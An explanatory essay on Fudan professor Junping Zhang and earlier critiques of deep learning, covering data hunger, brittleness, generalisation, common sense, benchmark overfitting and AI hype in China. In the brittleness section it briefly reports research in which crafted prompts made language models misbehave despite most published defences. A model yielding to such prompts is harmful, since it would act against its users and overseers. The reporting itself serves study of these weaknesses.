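# Junping Zhang's essays on the limits of deep learning before ChatGPT

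## Who is Junping Zhang, and what did Zhang publish before ChatGPT?

Junping Zhang (张军平) is a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai who works on machine learning and also writes about artificial intelligence for general readers in China. Most of the AI those readers encountered in the 2010s used deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks to perform a task by adjusting their parameters on data. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Sceptics writing before then were responding to image recognisers, game-playing programs and translation software, and couldn't tailor their arguments to later systems. Little of Zhang's writing from before ChatGPT's release is easy to find.

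### Research at Fudan

According to X-MOL, a Chinese site that indexes academics, Zhang supervises doctoral students in computer science at Fudan and is a deputy director of the committee on hybrid intelligence at the Chinese Association of Automation. The profile, whose newest papers date from 2024, lists Zhang as having more than 100 papers and nearly 5,000 citations. Zhang's fields are machine learning, image processing, biometrics (identifying people by their bodies or movements), intelligent transport and weather prediction.

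In the early papers, Zhang mostly looks for simple shapes hidden in data with many measurements, and applies the methods to motorway traffic and faces. By the late 2010s much of the work was deep learning. The best-known example is probably GaitSet, which Zhang published with Hanqing Chao, Yiwei He and Jianfeng Feng in 2019. It identifies people by their walk, and it treats the silhouettes from a video as a set, so their order doesn't matter. On a standard test collection, GaitSet identified the right person 95.0% of the time when people walked normally, 87.2% when they carried a bag and 70.4% when they wore a coat. Zhang and colleagues present the last two figures as a sign of robustness, which was fair by the standards of the time, though accuracy was still about 25 percentage points lower with a coat than in normal walking.

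Zhang has also worked on the theory of generalisation, meaning a model's ability to perform well on cases that were not in its training data. A 2018 paper with Xinxing Wu concerns "concentration inequalities", which limit how far an average over a sample can stray from the true average. The simplest textbook version goes like this. Fix a model in advance and test it on $n$ independent examples. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

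$$\text{true error} \le \text{measured error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the added term is about 1.2 percentage points. It has to be larger if the model was chosen for doing well on those same examples, as it is in training, and much of the theory is about how much larger. The formula also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the sample. This assumption fails under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on.

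None of these papers is a public argument about the limits of AI, but they show that Zhang was building deep-learning systems and proving results about learning algorithms in the same years as the popular writing.

### The books, and the missing essays

"Junping Zhang" is a common name, and X-MOL warns its users about namesakes when it fetches new papers. The popular books are fairly safe to attribute, because two of them appear in the same publication list as the Fudan research.

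The relevant book is 爱犯错的智能体 (roughly, "intelligent agents that love to make mistakes"), which Tsinghua University Press published in 2019. The list also gives an English title, *Errors Favor Intelligent Beings*, but no details beyond the title, publisher and year. The title would fit at least two different books. One would argue that human errors, such as visual illusions, are a side effect of useful mental shortcuts, so a machine without them is missing something. The other would focus on the mistakes machines make. Without the text, it is impossible to tell which Zhang wrote, so the book can't yet count as evidence for any particular view of Zhang's about deep learning.

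The second book, 高质量读研 (Posts and Telecom Press, 2021), is a guide for students on writing papers and doing research, judging by its subtitle. It probably has little bearing on the limits of AI.

Web searches up to December 2026 found no text of any Zhang essay from before 2022 and no reliable list of titles or dates. The essays may still exist, because much Chinese popular science from those years was published on WeChat public accounts, Weibo, the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the ScienceNet blogs, which the searches did not cover thoroughly. For now, the dated record of Zhang's public writing before ChatGPT consists of two book titles, which don't show when or where Zhang first made a given argument.

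The later material is easier to access. In August 2025 the newspaper Hunan Daily described Zhang's 人工智能的边界 ("The Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence") as a book that uses stories and cartoons to take readers through AI in 15 basic disciplines. It printed the preface, but the engineer Chai Hongfeng (柴洪峰, 2025) wrote that, so it isn't evidence of Zhang's own opinions. In September 2026 two Shanghai outlets covered talks by Zhang: the business news service Yicai (第一财经), in *复旦大学教授张军平：AI时代人类需守住三种能力* (2026), and the newspaper Wenhui Daily (文汇报), in *小狗会的题AI却不会，这场讲座让人“放下焦虑”* (2026). All three outlets place Zhang at Fudan's School of Computing and Intelligent Innovation, so they appear to be about the same person.

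Zhang's statements from 2026 are reliable evidence of Zhang's views that year, but weak evidence of those views in 2018 or 2019. By 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, Zhang could have dropped the claims that failed.

### How a deep network learns from examples

Any claim about what deep learning can't do depends on how training works, and you can learn most of that from a network small enough to check by hand.

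A picture made of two pixels, each dark (0) or bright (1), contains an edge if the pixels differ. The task is to output 1 if there is an edge and 0 if there isn't. A person labels all four possible pictures, giving a 1 to $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and a 0 to $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$.

An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through an "activation function". As yeasy, in *本章小结*, a chapter of a Chinese beginner's guide, explains, this last step is what lets a network fit complicated patterns. The usual function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. One such neuron can't solve the edge task, whatever its weights. Two of them feeding a third unit can:

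$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a x_1 + b x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(c x_1 + d x_2), \quad y = v_1 h_1 + v_2 h_2.$$

Real networks start from random weights, but to keep the arithmetic short, we start with $a = d = 0.5$, $b = c = -0.5$ and $v_1 = v_2 = 0.6$. For the picture $(1,0)$, the first neuron gives 0.5 and the second gives 0, so the output is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. The label is 1, so the squared error is $(0.3 - 1)^2 = 0.49$.

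Now calculus gives the rate at which the error changes with each weight:

- For $v_1$ it is $2(0.3 - 1) \times 0.5 = -0.7$.
- For $a$ it is $2(0.3 - 1) \times 0.6 \times 1 = -0.84$.
- For the other four weights it is zero, because they had no effect on this output.

A negative rate means raising the weight lowers the error, so the program raises each weight by a small fraction of the size of its rate. If that fraction is a tenth, $v_1$ becomes 0.67 and $a$ becomes 0.584. The output for $(1,0)$ is now about 0.39 and the error about 0.37. This is gradient descent, which yeasy compares to walking down a mountain in the dark by following the slope underfoot.

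The step also changes the network's output for $(1,1)$ from exactly 0, which was right, to about 0.06. When training returns to that picture, the error pushes $a$ and $b$ down a little. After many rounds, the weights settle where both pictures come out right, and the first neuron has become a detector for "bright on the left, dark on the right" without anyone writing that rule into the program.

But suppose the person who collected the pictures left out $(0,1)$. The second neuron gives 0 on all three remaining pictures, so its weights never change. After a million rounds, the network is nearly perfect on its training data, but its output for $(0,1)$ is still 0.3. What the network learns about an edge doesn't transfer to the edge's mirror image. One standard remedy is to add flipped copies of every picture to the training set, which works well when someone has anticipated the gap.

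Chinese readers of the period sometimes got a more optimistic account. *深度学习不能跟人工智能画上等号* ("Deep learning cannot be equated with AI"), an explainer from around 2015, contrasts older systems, for which people labelled each dog picture by hand, with deep learning, in which the computer works out legs, tails and eyes from a pile of pictures on its own. The description of deep learning is roughly right, since the network does find its own features, but the contrast is wrong for the systems that made headlines, because they also learned from labels. ImageNet, the picture collection behind the record that the explainer celebrates, holds over 14 million hand-annotated images, according to a note in an annotated copy of Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*.

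### The boom in China, 2012 to 2021

ImageNet was also the basis of a yearly contest, which served as a benchmark, a fixed set of scored test tasks used to compare models. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network, later called AlexNet. They trained its roughly 60 million weights on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. With five guesses allowed per picture, AlexNet missed 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the next best entry, when a gain of one or two percentage points was considered good for a year. Gary Grossman (格罗斯曼), in *从聊天机器人到超级智能*, credits AlexNet more than any other development with the decade's surge in AI, partly because it showed how much graphics chips, which do many small calculations at once, could speed up training.

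Companies could copy this. The search company Baidu opened a deep-learning institute in 2013, and about two years later it reported an ImageNet error rate of 5.98% using a purpose-built supercomputer. Chinese start-ups applied the same methods to face recognition. In the 2025 preface, Chai dates China's current AI wave from 2012 and attributes it to better models, better data and more computing power, giving face recognition in railway stations and airports as the first example.

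The wider public learned about deep learning later, through AlphaGo, a Go program from the London company DeepMind that beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Go has far too many positions for a computer to search them all, and many players had thought a machine win was years off. Part of AlphaGo was trained by the same method as the edge detector, on a huge scale. DeepMind trained a network on some 30 million positions from human games, with the human's move as the label, until it predicted 57% of such moves correctly. The program then improved by playing against itself, and during a match it combined its networks with a search through possible continuations.

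Wang Fei-Yue (王飞跃, 2021) argues in *平行哲学* that AlphaGo suddenly made people aware of AI's power. Wang works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and has written several papers with Zhang, but the argument is Wang's own. It fits well enough with Chai's earlier date if engineers changed their minds in 2012 and everyone else did in 2016.

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, 3–0. That July Wenhui Daily held a public discussion between humanities scholars and scientists in Shanghai. In Wenhui Daily's *人工智能：边原创冲刺边伦理“刹车”* (2017), the humanities scholar Yu Hai compared the defeat to the blows that Copernicus, Marx and Freud had dealt to human pride, but granted that AI could still do rather little. Wei Hui, one of the scientists, thought people had badly underestimated the complexity of human intelligence and saw how difficult it was only when they tried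 to simulate it. Wenhui Daily (文汇报, 2017) reported the next day that an engineer in the audience had asked about the historian Yuval Noah Harari's forecast that people then living would see an "inorganic" human species move to Mars. Yu replied that machines so far had intelligence without consciousness.

In the same month the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan to make the country a world centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan a year. Money and attention followed. When Zhang's book came out in 2019, ordinary Chinese readers mostly encountered AI in cameras at gates, voice assistants and translation apps. Large language models already existed, and in June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced one with 1.75 trillion parameters, Wudao 2.0, but very few people outside the field had ever typed a question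 into such a model.

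## What did Zhang say deep learning could not do, and has it held up?

Critics writing before ChatGPT argued mainly that deep learning needs too much data, breaks on small changes, generalises poorly and lacks common sense. Zhang may well have made all four arguments, but the essays are missing, so there is no wording, date or example of Zhang's to examine. The newspaper reports of Zhang's two talks in September 2026 cover common sense and, more loosely, generalisation. The arguments about data and small changes appear below as other people made them at the time.

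### Data

Shortly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Pei Wang (王培, 2016), an AI researcher at Temple University in the United States, explained to Chinese readers why learning programs need so many examples. In *为何学习程序会被愚弄* ("Why learning programs get fooled"), he imagines a program that has to learn the formula $Z = X^2 - Y$ from only two samples, in which the inputs (2, 3) give 1 and (4, 7) give 9. The point (3, 5) lies halfway between them, so the program might sensibly guess 5, the average of 1 and 9, but the formula gives 4.

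In this example, adding samples to halve the gap between them cuts the error at the midpoint from 1 to 0.25. But halving the gap in every direction takes roughly four times as many samples with two inputs and a thousand times as many with ten. A small colour photograph has over 100,000 inputs. Deep learning needs far fewer pictures than this suggests because real photographs share a lot of structure and are a tiny fraction of all possible grids of colours, but AlexNet still needed over a million labelled photographs.

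The American psychologist Gary Marcus made the complaint more pointedly in *Deep Learning* (2018), which lists ten concerns about the method. A person who is told that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 can immediately work out whether they have any. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no way to learn an abstraction from a definition like this, and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples.

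That was fair in 2018, but it held for only about two years. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI gave their language model GPT-3 definitions of invented words, such as "farduddle", which meant to jump up and down really fast. GPT-3 then used the words in sensible sentences without any change to its weights.

Getting to that point took an enormous amount of text, though. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for training language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, which is less than one two-thousandth as much. This comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently children learn from words, since they also see and handle the things people talk about, and their brains don't start from random weights.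 Researchers are slowly narrowing the gap. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Konwoo Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimates that its best recipe could match a standard one with about a fifth of the data, if computing power were unlimited.

Pei Wang also pointed out that AlphaGo couldn't review a game and use the lesson in the next one. As with the edge detector, each new lesson disturbs earlier ones, so the program had to go back through many old examples, perhaps all of them. A chatbot in 2026 can use your correction for the rest of a conversation, but its weights don't change, so the lesson is lost afterwards unless other software saves it. Deep learning still needs a lot of data to produce a capable model, though that model can often learn a new task from very little.

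### Brittleness

In July 2020 the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly reported, without giving a source, that an image recogniser would mistake an upside-down fire engine for a large sled and a close-up of a bus window for a punching bag. Both examples match ones in *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), a paper by Michael Alcorn and colleagues.

Alcorn and colleagues used 3D computer models to make pictures of familiar objects in different poses, then showed them to Inception-v3, a Google network trained on ImageNet. For objects that the network recognised easily in their usual poses, it got 97% of the possible poses wrong. Of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong, AlexNet also got 99.9% wrong and ResNet-50 got 99.4% wrong.

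All three had learned from the same photographs, so the photographs are the most likely cause. People usually photograph fire engines standing on their wheels. The edge detector failed in the same way when nobody had shown it the mirror image. Geoffrey Hinton's group had already warned in 2017, in a passage Marcus quotes, that covering new viewpoints might take exponentially more labelled pictures. The 97% figure counts all poses equally, including many that a car's camera would almost never record, so it isn't an estimate of how often a recogniser fails on the road.

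Adversarial examples are worse in one respect, because the picture can look completely normal. Jiang Yugang, then dean of computer science at Fudan, told Xinmin Weekly that a little interference could stop a model recognising a panda, or make it read an 80 km/h speed-limit sign as a stop sign. Jiang was a colleague of Zhang's, but we can't infer Zhang's views from that.

The arithmetic behind the panda is simple. Suppose a network scores a picture by multiplying each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adding up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can nudge every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score. The total change is

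$$\Delta s = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 inputs. If the average weight has size 0.01 and each input changes by 0.7% of its range in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.03. Real networks aren't this simple, but Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that the same method works on them. Their altered picture of a panda looked unchanged to a person, but the network was 99.3% confident that it showed a gibbon.

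Pei Wang thought the cause was more fundamental. A person recognises a penguin partly by its head, body and wings, which mean something on their own. A network's intermediate features need only help it reach the right final answer, so the network can combine them into nonsense when given an unfamiliar input, and nobody can say which step went wrong.

Unusual poses have become less of a problem. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Netta Ollikka and colleagues (2024) found that most of the models they tested were still brittle, but Google's Gemini 1.5 did very well. They also found that people given only a brief glimpse did about as badly as the networks. This suggests that some of the human advantage comes from having time to think, and a 2019 image recogniser could not spend longer on a difficult picture.

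Deliberate attacks remain a serious problem. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures, the best classifiers are right nearly 100% of the time on ordinary images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached 74% under attack, then a record. They predicted that accuracy under attack would level off at around 90% even with bigger models and more data. They estimated a similar limit for people, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label is no longer right. Language models have a similar weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompts designed to make a model misbehave. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack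 success rates near zero. Of the four arguments, brittleness has probably held up best, at least under deliberate attack.

### Generalisation

Pei Wang's formula also shows why the position of a new case matters. At (3, 5), between the two samples, the straight-line guess is off by 1. At (10, 19), outside them, the same line predicts 33, while the formula gives 81. Marcus calls the first kind of problem interpolation and the second extrapolation, and argues that deep learning is good only at interpolation.

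Most of Marcus's examples are models that seemed to have learned an idea but hadn't. DeepMind's game-playing system had apparently discovered that the best way to win Breakout, a brick-breaking video game, was to dig a tunnel through the bricks. A more efficient successor to that system failed when researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Language models of the time had similar trouble. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested 16 models that answered questions about short passages. Adding an irrelevant sentence to each passage reduced the models' average accuracy from 75% to 36%.

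In a third example, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in 2017 that networks failed badly when they had to combine familiar words in unfamiliar ways. Their 2023 paper *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* describes how they trained an ordinary kind of network on a long series of small puzzles, each with its own made-up words, to give it practice in combining them. The network then did about as well as people on new puzzles of that sort, but not on kinds of generalisation it hadn't practised. So the 2017 failure was at least partly due to training, and Lake and Baroni didn't have to add a separate system of rules to fix it.

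The strongest recent evidence against Marcus's argument comes from mathematics. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only polynomials. One such map is $F(x, y) = (x + y^2,\ y)$. Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches the space around each point, is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2y\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1.$$

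Another polynomial map, $(u, v) \mapsto (u - v^2,\ v)$, undoes it. The conjecture was that whenever this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original. Refuting it requires a map that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place.

Mathematicians had worked on the Jacobian conjecture since 1939. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that it is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (July 2026), in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample", noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to have been found by brute force.

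Nobody had a counterexample before, so the model had no worked answer to copy. It may still have been interpolating, as a defender of Marcus could argue, but between mathematical methods instead of between answers. If interpolation includes that, knowing that a model interpolates no longer helps much in predicting what it can't do. The result is weaker evidence about reliability, because mathematicians can discard any number of failed attempts and keep the one that works, which a self-driving car can't do.

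### Common sense and the bamboo pole

At a public lecture in Shanghai's Yangpu district, reported in late September 2026, Zhang cited the problem of getting a ten-metre bamboo pole through a city gate. According to Wenhui Daily's summary, a large language model is very good at mathematics but may get this problem wrong, while a small dog knows to turn the pole and walk through.

A ten-metre pole fits through a gate 3 metres wide and 4 metres high if it is carried end first, because it then needs a gap of only a few centimetres. A model might go wrong by calculating the gate's diagonal, $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ metres, and concluding that the pole is too long. The diagonal matters only if the pole is laid flat across the opening.

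This is fairly thin evidence about AI in 2026. Wenhui Daily doesn't name a model or give the exact question, so the failure may come from an older system. The puzzle also resembles an ancient Chinese joke in which a man can't get a long pole through a gate, either upright or sideways, until an old man advises him to saw it in half. A model could know the answer from the joke, and people have evidently long found it plausible that a person might miss it. A fairer test would use many gates and poles, including some cases where the pole can't get through, such as a gate with a solid wall two metres behind it.

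Zhang drew a general lesson from the pole, that what is hard for people is easy for machines, and the reverse. This is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that it was easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than see and move like a one-year-old. Zhang used evolution to explain the paradox in the other talk, on 12 September. According to Yicai, Zhang said evolution on Earth has taken nearly four billion years and that AI can't easily imitate the result.

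Moravec gave much the same explanation. It explains well why seeing and walking feel easy to us, since evolution has had a very long time to refine them, but it's less convincing as a forecast. Vision is hundreds of millions of years old, yet face recognition was working in Chinese railway stations within a few years of AlexNet. Engineers don't have to repeat evolution's search, and they've moved fastest where they had plenty of recorded examples. They have billions of photographs and pages of text, but very few recordings of how a hand feels its way around a bamboo pole. If that shortage is the main obstacle, it could shrink quickly as companies collect data from robots.

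For now, the evidence on physical skill is mixed. In "Can language models drive a humanoid robot?", Artificial Analysis (November 2026) gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. With so few episodes, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, and probably more because episodes of the same task aren't independent. The result is impressive for a general-purpose model, but it still failed often. The test also can't isolate common sense, because a robot that drops a box may have understood what to do with it but moved its hand badly.

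### Standardised tasks and statistical output

Yicai quotes Zhang as conceding at the September forum that once people can standardise a learning-related task and turn it into a procedure, AI can do it better than they can. Zhang therefore expected white-collar work of this kind to be more exposed to AI than manual work. It's impossible to tell whether this was a change of mind without comparing it with the essays.

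Whether Zhang's claim holds up depends on what "standardise" means. If it means that people already know the steps, the claim is too cautious, because nobody had a procedure for finding a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Mathematicians did have a standard way to check one. If checking is enough, the claim fits the mathematics much better and also helps explain why progress is harder to measure in work where experts disagree about what a good result looks like.

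Zhang also said that AI's output is still essentially a statistical result and so can't reflect individuality. Language models do produce their output statistically. They assign a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far, and usually pick one at random according to those probabilities. But this doesn't prevent the output from reflecting individuality, because the probabilities depend on the text so far. If you give a model ten of your letters, it will start to favour your phrases. A more defensible claim is that chatbots tend towards typical answers when they are given nothing personal to work with.

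One of Zhang's own examples counts against this view, because it shows that a purely statistical program can do something that would be very unlikely given its human training examples. In the Yangpu lecture, Zhang discussed at length move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee, which professionals first called a bad move and later recognised as brilliant. Wenhui Daily describes it as a move that had never appeared in thousands of years of human games. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000, but chose it because its search rated the position highly.

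Marcus likewise called deep learning essentially a statistical technique, though nothing suggests that either writer influenced the other. Marcus thought deep learning might be approaching a wall, and that researchers would have to add other techniques to reach human-like general intelligence. Zhang, by contrast, told the September forum that there is no need to describe the human mind with the simple rules people have worked out over thousands of years, and that AI can use data and computing power to learn more complicated ones. Deep learning hasn't hit the wall that Marcus anticipated in 2018. Whether he was right about needing other techniques is harder to judge, because today's systems do use search, ordinary software and proof checkers, but a large trained network selects what to try.

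## What did Zhang say about benchmarks and about AI hype in China?

Without the missing essays, we can't yet tell from Zhang's own words which scores or systems Zhang criticised, who was to blame for the hype in Zhang's view, or what Zhang proposed instead. We also can't confirm that Zhang argued in the essay on "assimilation" that deep learning was crowding out other research.

Other researchers, many of them in China, argued about these issues between 2016 and 2021, and enough has happened since to check who was right.

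### Scores that beat people

The optimists based much of their case on benchmarks. A few weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Deng Zhidong (邓志东, 2016), a professor at Tsinghua University, published *关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议*, proposals for developing China's AI industry. Deng argued that deep learning was ready for large-scale use, citing networks that had matched or beaten people at several recognition tasks and at video games. The scores were impressive, but the comparisons with people were weaker than they looked.

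On ImageNet, Google's error rate had fallen to 3.08%, against 5.1% for humans. The human figure comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2015) by Olga Russakovsky and colleagues, and is the score of one person who practised and then labelled 1,500 pictures. A second person, who had practised less, got 12.0% wrong on a smaller sample. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include more than 100 dog breeds, so the network's advantage was partly in telling similar breeds apart.

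Deng also cited Labeled Faces in the Wild, a test of whether two photographs show the same person. People scored 97.53% and Google's FaceNet scored 99.63%, or about 148 mistakes against 22 on the test's 6,000 pairs. But the people in that comparison saw only tightly cropped faces. When they saw the whole photographs, they scored 99.20%, or about 48 mistakes. The cropped version is arguably the fairer comparison with a program that uses only faces, but a guard at a station gate sees the whole person.

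Deng overstated DeepMind's video game results by writing that its program had reached or passed the level of professional players in 29 of 49 Atari games. In DeepMind's paper, those 29 are the games in which the program got more than 75% of a professional tester's score.

### Tuning to the test

A team can also raise its score without building a much better system. In May 2015 Baidu reported an ImageNet error rate of 4.58%, just ahead of Google's 4.82%. The contest's organisers then found that Baidu had sent results to the scoring server at least 200 times in under six months, when the limit was two a week. They barred Baidu from submitting for a year.

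Extra attempts help because every score includes some luck. On 100,000 test pictures, a system with a true error rate of 4.6% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.046 \times 0.954}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.07 \text{ percentage points}.$$

If 200 equally good systems made independent errors, luck alone would improve the best score among them by about 0.18 points, which is most of Baidu's 0.24-point lead. Variants of one system make mostly the same mistakes, so luck would help them less. But a team that uses each score to decide what to change next can gain more.

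The decade of progress on ImageNet was real, though the scores exaggerated how well the networks would do elsewhere. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set, copying the original procedure as closely as they could, and reported the results in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and improvements on the old test went with even larger improvements on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the networks couldn't generalize to slightly harder pictures, not because researchers had tuned their models to the old ones.

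Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor who helped start the ImageNet contest, complained more mildly in Fortune China's *警惕人工智能热* (2017) that everyone talked about ImageNet's successes but rarely about the failures. Zhang and colleagues were more open about weak results in their GaitSet paper. They reported all three of the system's accuracies, whose average of 84.2% would have hidden how much worse it did when people wore coats.

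### Two later tests

SWE-bench Verified is a more recent example of a benchmark going wrong. It has 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model gets the code and a description of the problem, and must write a fix that passes tests it hasn't seen. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

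Having already seen a problem inflates a model's score, while a bad test lowers it. People were right to distrust the score, but they couldn't safely assume it was too high. It's a little discouraging that OpenAI had paid software developers to check these 500 problems in 2024 so that the faulty ones could be removed.

The obvious response is to test models on work that somebody paid for. Mazeika and colleagues did this in "Remote Labor Index" (October 2025), using about 240 freelance projects in areas such as design, architecture and video. People judge whether the AI's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects, or about six. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3%, or roughly 100 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2 in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026).

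With so few projects, the margin of error is about six points either way, far too small to explain the rise. The improvement is strong evidence against the view that AI only gets better at exams. But the index leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, so the result doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of freelance work. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored only about 21% in Anthropic's table.

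According to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Song-Chun Zhu (朱松纯), who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks that general AI must be able to complete unlimited tasks, not just a predefined set, and find tasks for itself. That's a reasonable definition of general intelligence, but no fixed test can fully measure it. This makes the claim that a machine lacks it very hard to disprove, because a critic can always name a task the test left out.

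### Who was to blame for the hype?

Zhu had been complaining about the public discussion of AI for years. In an essay from late 2017, when he was a professor in Los Angeles, he wrote that publicity and policy had run ahead of understanding, and mocked the result as "entertainment AI". He blamed company publicity departments and the media, which gave researchers grand titles they hadn't asked for and repeatedly featured a black hole physicist predicting the end of humanity. He thought this confused ordinary people and made them worry about their jobs because of claims that had little scientific basis.

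Li had seen some of this at her own talks. Caixin Global's *Leading Stanford Scientist Warns of ‘AI Winter’* (2017) describes scholars, investors and "fanatics" crowding round to ask about the robots in the television series *Westworld*. Li wanted society to "contain expectations" to keep any technology bubble from growing too big. She was then helping to run a machine-learning unit at Google Cloud, so some of the warnings came from inside the industry.

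Deng would have agreed with some of this. He dismissed talk of human extinction as alarmist and thought machines that could reason like people were still a long way off. He also criticised Chinese research for being scattered, repetitive and shallow, and for chasing world rankings, personal titles, funding and papers. He proposed more state organisation, including a Chinese version of DARPA (the American defence research agency) and national centres for collecting data. Zhu also thought China had a problem with superficial work, but Deng believed the country had a short window to overtake its rivals and should spend heavily to use it.

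Deng also repeated some hype, writing that IBM's Watson could already diagnose certain diseases as well as top doctors. A University of Texas audit later found that the university's MD Anderson Cancer Center had spent $62 million on a Watson project that never reached routine use with patients. IBM sold much of its health-data business in 2022.

He also reported that most investors and companies expected applications to take off within two to five years. In December 2021, Wenhui Daily covered an industry white paper that described a "capital winter" in Chinese AI since 2020 and gave inflated expectations as an important cause. Investors had hoped for results in two to four years, as with mobile internet companies, but fitting AI into the core of a traditional business took longer. In 2020, 62.3% of funding deals for AI start-ups were second-round (Series B) or later, which suggests that few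 new companies were starting.

The white paper supports the critics on timing, but it's weak evidence that hype did more damage in China than elsewhere. The newspaper's two examples of failed companies, the chip designer Wave Computing and the accounting service ScaleFactor, were both American. ScaleFactor had raised $100 million for software that supposedly produced financial reports automatically, but outsourced workers did part of the work. And valuations of the stronger AI companies kept rising through the slump.

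Critics of hype also made bad predictions. At the event Fortune China covered, Michael Jordan, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, said chatbots gave vague replies to suit the context and couldn't say anything true about the real world. This was a fair description of chatbots in 2017. But Jordan also thought human language was too complex for existing techniques such as deep learning to master fully, and ChatGPT, a deep-learning system, came out five years later.

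A "Billy Zhang" went further in a 2019 article, saying that AI would never surpass human intelligence. The blogger Qin Longji (秦陇纪, 2019) translated the article in *人工智能：什么是真实的？什么是炒作？*. Nothing links Billy Zhang to Junping Zhang, and Billy Zhang mentions a research project on the molecular structure of surface films, which doesn't fit Junping Zhang's career. Billy Zhang is right that people sometimes passed off human work as AI, and also argues that accurate weather forecasting needs much more research into first principles and finer data. AFP reported in "AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots" (November 2026) that a Google DeepMind model trained on past weather was making three-day hurricane forecasts as good, on average, as earlier models' two-day ones.

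### Did deep learning crowd out other research?

The closest match to the argument Zhang may have made comes from Chen Xiaoliang (陈孝良, 2016) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *小样本的类人概念学习与大数据的深度强化学习*, Chen complained that China had rushed into deep learning and AlphaGo while American scientists stayed calm, and that China had almost ignored an important rival method.

The rival was Bayesian program learning, which Brenden Lake and colleagues had published in *Science* in December 2015. It learns to write an unfamiliar character from a single example. The program treats a character as a set of pen strokes, splits each stroke wherever the pen pauses, and records how the strokes join. Having learned from other alphabets which strokes and joins are likely, it can infer a plausible way to draw the new character and then draw variations of it.

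In one test, the program saw a new character once and had to pick out another copy from 20 candidates. It got 3.3% wrong, compared with 4.5% for people and 8.0% for the better of two deep networks. Chen had a real case that an unfashionable method could do something important better than deep learning could at the time. But the case was narrow, because somebody had to tell the program that characters consist of strokes, and a photograph of a street has no equally simple description.

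Chen's contrast between China and America is doubtful. Deng's proposals, in the same journal issue, list Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM among the companies investing in AI and hiring its leading researchers. The best evidence that AI research narrowed is also international. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Joel Klinger and colleagues analysed AI preprints and found that the range of topics had stopped growing, and that work involving companies covered a narrower range than purely academic work. Their analysis doesn't show what the neglected methods would have achieved with more money.

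A related worry in China was about basic research. In 2019 people began discussing the "Xu Kuangdi question" of how many people in the country worked on fundamental algorithms. Xu is a former president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Qin's post quotes Wan Suiren (万遂人), a professor at Southeast University, as saying that there were extremely few such people and that China's AI applications would struggle to go deeper without them. The post doesn't quote Xu, and the original remark hasn't turned up in any established outlet, so its exact wording is uncertain.

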